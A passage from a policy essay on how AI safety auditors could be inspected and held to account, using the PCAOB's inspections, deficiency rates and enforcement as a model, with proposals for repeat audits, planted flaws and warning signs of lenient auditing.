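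The second IVO would apparently have the same right of access as the first, so it could properly repeat the assessment. But the bill doesn't set a minimum number of repeats or require that they be chosen at random, so an under secretary who wanted to avoid controversy could order none. It also doesn't require a different IVO, so a developer told to obtain a new assessment might hire Larch again to check its own work. Regulations could require a fixed share of findings to be repeated each year by a different IVO.

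As its other check, the bill would require Congress's audit office to report yearly on IVOs and their independence and to recommend changes to the law or its administration. IVOs would have to report their funding sources and revenue to the under secretary, and the office could use those figures to see which auditors were becoming dependent on one client. But an independent auditor can still do poor work, and the bill doesn't require the office to check whether the IVOs' findings were right. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, when few IVOs, if any, would have finished an assessment.

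### Inspecting the working papers

An inspector can learn a lot from Larch's plans, questions, raw answers and drafts without access to the developer's systems. These papers may show that Larch reported a test it never ran or left out a bad result. They are less useful if Larch avoided the test altogether or kept the result out of its files.

This problem is partly solvable in AI testing because the computers that run the model can record every question and answer. An inspector could compare that record with Larch's report. Larch has good reason to object to the developer keeping the record, since the developer could use it to study Larch's tests. A third party could instead store a sealed copy that only inspectors may open.

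The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects the working papers of company auditors in the United States. Every year it inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine and which parts to read, without input from the firm. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, inspectors select most audits because they think the company's accounts are more likely to contain a serious error, and they select some at random.

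According to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* (2026), inspectors read the audit papers, interview the audit team and discuss possible faults with the firm. If they still see a problem, they put it in writing and the firm can reply. The board then decides whether the problem belongs in the inspection report.

The best-known figure in these reports is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough suitable evidence for its opinion. The rates below, for the six largest firms, come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

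| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value. Their combined rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). It rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, before falling to 20% and then 8%.

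An auditor can reach the right opinion on too little evidence, so a deficiency doesn't mean that the auditor lied, or even that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether the opinion was right, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's books or managers. The deficiency rate also can't be applied to all of a firm's audits, because inspectors mainly choose risky ones. If they choose harder audits one year, the rate may rise even though the firm's work is no worse.

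### What the latest PCAOB results might mean

EY attributes its 5% rate, its best ever, to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether better auditing explains the whole change. Earlier trends pointed to a combined Big Four rate of 14% or 17% in 2025, but the rate fell from 20% to 8%. The post puts the odds of that fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, which makes luck an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors picked.

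The post suggests that the board, or the SEC, which oversees it, may have removed findings after firms objected. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report. The board dated all the Big Four reports on the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, possibly because firms challenged drafts. The post describes this as speculation, and outsiders can't check it because the law keeps the process secret. An AI inspectorate could avoid some of this doubt by publishing how many draft findings it dropped after auditors objected.

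The PCAOB is also politically weaker than it was. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports that the SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52%. The SEC's chairman called the cuts a check on the board's considerable authority over audit firms. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports that in 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement cases against auditors before its chair left and only five under the acting chair who took over in July. The board is still active, however, and in November 2026 it created five specialised enforcement units, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement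 Division* (2026).

The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality controls and use individual audits mainly to confirm how those controls work. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he argued that a "non-statistical sample" of audits gives an incomplete view of a firm. He cited Arthur Andersen, where people knew the right answer but the firm didn't make sure that answer prevailed.

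That is a good reason to ask who at Larch can overrule a tester, but relying on the answer alone would be risky. The makers of the PIP breast implants had a quality system that looked fine on paper. The PCAOB says it will keep reviewing individual audits. But Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 it also proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls.

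### A PCAOB for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set minimum standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and publish analysis of the market. It could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious cases to the authorities. Government approval would give its standards legitimacy, and as a private body it could pay staff more than a government department can.

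The new body would also study ways to inspect audits, including having a separate auditor repeat one with equivalent access. PCAOB inspectors can't do that because they have access only to the auditor, not the company being audited. To have audits repeated, an AI body would need legal powers over developers as well as auditors, or at least contracts that give a second team access.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside both AI and auditing, so that no single government or industry controls the body. Several governments could appoint and remove board members. One administration was recently able to replace almost the whole board of the PCAOB, which strengthens the case for sharing this power among governments. But a developer might be reluctant to open its most sensitive systems to inspectors who answer to several governments,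 and those governments might not trust one another with the findings.

Staffing would be difficult too. The PCAOB had more than 500 experienced inspectors when it set its 2026 budget, according to a PCAOB statement. That may be more people than worked on outside AI assessment worldwide at the end of 2025. An AI inspectorate could begin with a small team and a few reports, but it would be hiring from the same groups it inspected.

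Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund independent analysis of audits, with public reports at least quarterly. The analysts could check whether an audit report is detailed enough for someone with similar access to reproduce the audit. They would have no power to demand an auditor's papers, though they could embarrass a careless one.

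### Planting known flaws

The reliability of a repeat audit depends on the second team. Planting a known flaw avoids that problem. The blind test for applicants measures Larch's skill but not its honesty with clients, because nobody in the test is paying it to be lenient.

To test whether Larch, an accredited auditor, reports honestly, the accreditor would have to arrange for one of Larch's paying clients, an AI developer, to plant a flaw without Larch knowing. The developer might weaken one safeguard in the copy of its system that it gives Larch, or remove an approval from its release records. When Larch raised the problem, the developer would ask for softer wording, as it might in a real dispute. The accreditor could then check whether the finding was still in the final report.

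The developer would have to cooperate, and it might warn Larch, particularly if it wanted to keep a friendly auditor, so only a few of its staff should know about the test. The accreditor would also have to reveal the flaw before Larch published its report or alarmed the government, so a mild flaw would be safer than an apparent biological weapons danger. If Larch doesn't report the flaw, the accreditor should read its working papers before accusing it of anything, because Larch may not have seen the flaw.

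### Publishing results, tracking lost clients and hearing complaints

Publishing inspection results lets customers avoid weak auditors and gives auditors a reason to improve. The PCAOB publishes more than 150 inspection reports a year, which name the audit firm but identify its clients only by letters. In AI, there are so few developers that readers could often guess which one was "Developer A". An accreditor could publish each auditor's totals over several years, rather than separate reports, and send the details to regulators.

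The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Its *Looking to the Future* says that the prospect of secrecy encourages firms to make real improvements. For AI, 12 months seems too long, because customers would keep relying on a flawed auditor through several model releases. Publication can also distort auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues warn that once a measure becomes a target, people pursue it for its own sake. An auditor could lower its deficiency rate by producing more paperwork or avoiding difficult clients.

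An accreditor should also record whether auditors lose clients after adverse reports. Suppose developers renew nine of ten contracts after clean reports but only two of four after adverse ones. This would be weak evidence that developers punish adverse reports, because even if the three lost contracts had nothing to do with the findings, at least two of them would fall among the four adverse reports about 18% of the time. To distinguish punishment from chance, the accreditor would need several years of records and each side's account of why a contract ended. The records would still not show which auditors kept their clients by softening their reports.

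Complaints can help an accreditor choose which audits to repeat. If an analyst reports that Larch hid a result, the chance that the accreditor repeats that audit rises from a tenth to near certainty. Subcontractors, developers' employees and competing auditors may also have relevant information. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of an auditor's honesty. Developers have more reason to complain about strict auditors than lenient ones, so the best auditor might receive the most complaints. The accreditor should judge each complaint on its evidence.

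### Signs that a scheme is failing

Some warning signs appear only when an accreditor looks at many audits together. Each of them can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Why it is worrying | Innocent explanation | What the accreditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor reports no adverse findings for two years | It may be hiding them, or avoiding tests that would produce them | Its clients may be careful, or may fix flaws before the final report | Repeat some of its tests and compare its drafts with its final reports |
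| Audits cover less each year | Developers may be refusing awkward requests, or auditors may have stopped making them | Auditors may have dropped tests that no longer tell them anything | Read the auditors' original plans and the requests that developers refused |
| Several developers move to one lenient auditor | They may be shopping for a clean report | It may be cheaper or faster, or the only auditor with time and a secure facility | Repeat more of its reports and compare them with the previous auditor's |
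| Auditors' staff take jobs with clients | They may have softened reports to win those jobs | Few other employers need their skills, and they may improve safety from inside | Compare their last few reports with those of colleagues who stayed |

The accreditor should decide in advance which signs will trigger a review, such as two years without an adverse finding or a second developer moving to the same auditor. Otherwise, an accreditor that doesn't want to upset the industry could accept an innocent explanation every time.
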